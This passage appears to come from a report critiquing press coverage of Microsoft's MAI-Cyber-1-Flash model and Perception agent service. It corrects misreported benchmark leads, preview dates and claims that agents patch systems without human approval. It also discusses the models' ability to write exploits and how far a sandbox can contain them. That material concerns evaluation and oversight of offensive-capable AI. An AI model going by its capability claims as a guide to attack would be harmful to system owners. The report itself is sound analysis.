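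Reporters warned readers to be careful by attributing the claims to Microsoft, but they did not reveal the main problem, which was that Microsoft had counted crashes from any flaw. They could hardly have discovered this from the launch post, because Microsoft did not explain its scoring until 13 August. They could, however, have checked simpler things, such as the size of Microsoft's lead. CyberScoop wrote that Microsoft's system was 12 points ahead of "the next-best", but the chart showed GPT-5.5-Cyber in second place, about 10 points behind.

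Microsoft's clarification seems to have had little effect on the coverage. The 12-point lead was still in Amir's article in September and in The Next Web's and CyberScoop's in November, uncorrected. The Decoder also kept it after 13 August. SecurityWeek's article was unchanged in October, but it had less to correct because it had given no margin when it reported that Microsoft's system came out ahead of its rivals.

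Microsoft shares the responsibility for this. Suleyman and Gallot added a note to their post but did not mention in it that they had removed the 12-point claim. The revised post is dated 13 August and still begins "Today we're announcing". A reader who followed a link from a July article would not find the number the article quoted or an explanation of its absence.

### Errors about availability and autonomy

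Several reports confused the model with the service, Perception. Axios and ITPro wrote that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash would enter public preview in August, but only Perception did. The model was in a private preview for approved customers. Axios had correctly reported a few lines earlier that Microsoft was not releasing the model publicly and would vet customers.

The Paypers' *Microsoft launches cybersecurity model and agentic platform* gave the date as 3 November instead of 3 August. Forrester described Perception's preview as private and open to a select group, which contradicted Microsoft's announcement. Forrester may have been close to the truth in practice, because Foley reported that the public preview was for business customers already testing MDASH.

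More seriously, the coverage made the agents sound too independent. The preview did not include repairs without human approval, but Axios wrote that the agents could "write and deploy software patches", and GeekWire wrote that software could quarantine a device or cut off access "on its own". Microsoft encouraged this reading by describing green agents that "take corrective actions".

SiliconANGLE was more careful, adding that high-impact actions needed a person's approval. Forrester gave the most concrete description, reporting that in Microsoft's demonstrations a green agent could write a fix and open a pull request on GitHub, a proposed change that developers can review before accepting. If more reports had included that detail, readers could have more easily judged Amir's worry about agents changing live systems.

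### What the launch reports left out

Most reports did make clear how MDASH divided the work between Microsoft's model and GPT-5.4, and several explained that Microsoft would vet customers.

But the launch reports by Axios, CyberScoop, Constellation Research, The Decoder, TechRadar, GeekWire, SiliconANGLE, SecurityWeek and The Next Web all omitted the model's score of zero on ExploitGym. The model card included that score, along with the details of size and network isolation that Amir reported. Mentioning the score would have improved his comparison with OpenAI in particular, because a model that scores zero on ExploitGym is a poor test of a sandbox.

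Without that result, the 96% was easy to misread. Axios described CyberGym as measuring the ability to write "working proof-of-concept exploits". Security researchers use that phrase for an input that triggers a flaw, but a general reader would probably imagine a finished attack.

The distinction also separates Microsoft's model from Google's. Popa and Flynn reported that Flash Cyber had found a memory flaw in one of Google's own sensitive services and written a reliable attack that got past two standard defences. The results are not directly comparable, because Google chose this single case and Microsoft's zero result may partly reflect refusals. Still, they suggest that two small models sold for much the same defensive job could differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

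The same nine reports also did not establish whether the US government had examined MAI-Cyber-1-Flash before its release, as it had GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the launch, Curry had said that Microsoft would probably face less pressure from Washington than its rivals had, but might still have to go through the same vetting as OpenAI. Confirmation either way would have helped readers judge GeekWire's claim about caution, and would have shown whether any public body had looked at the model that Microsoft's unnamed assessor had approved.
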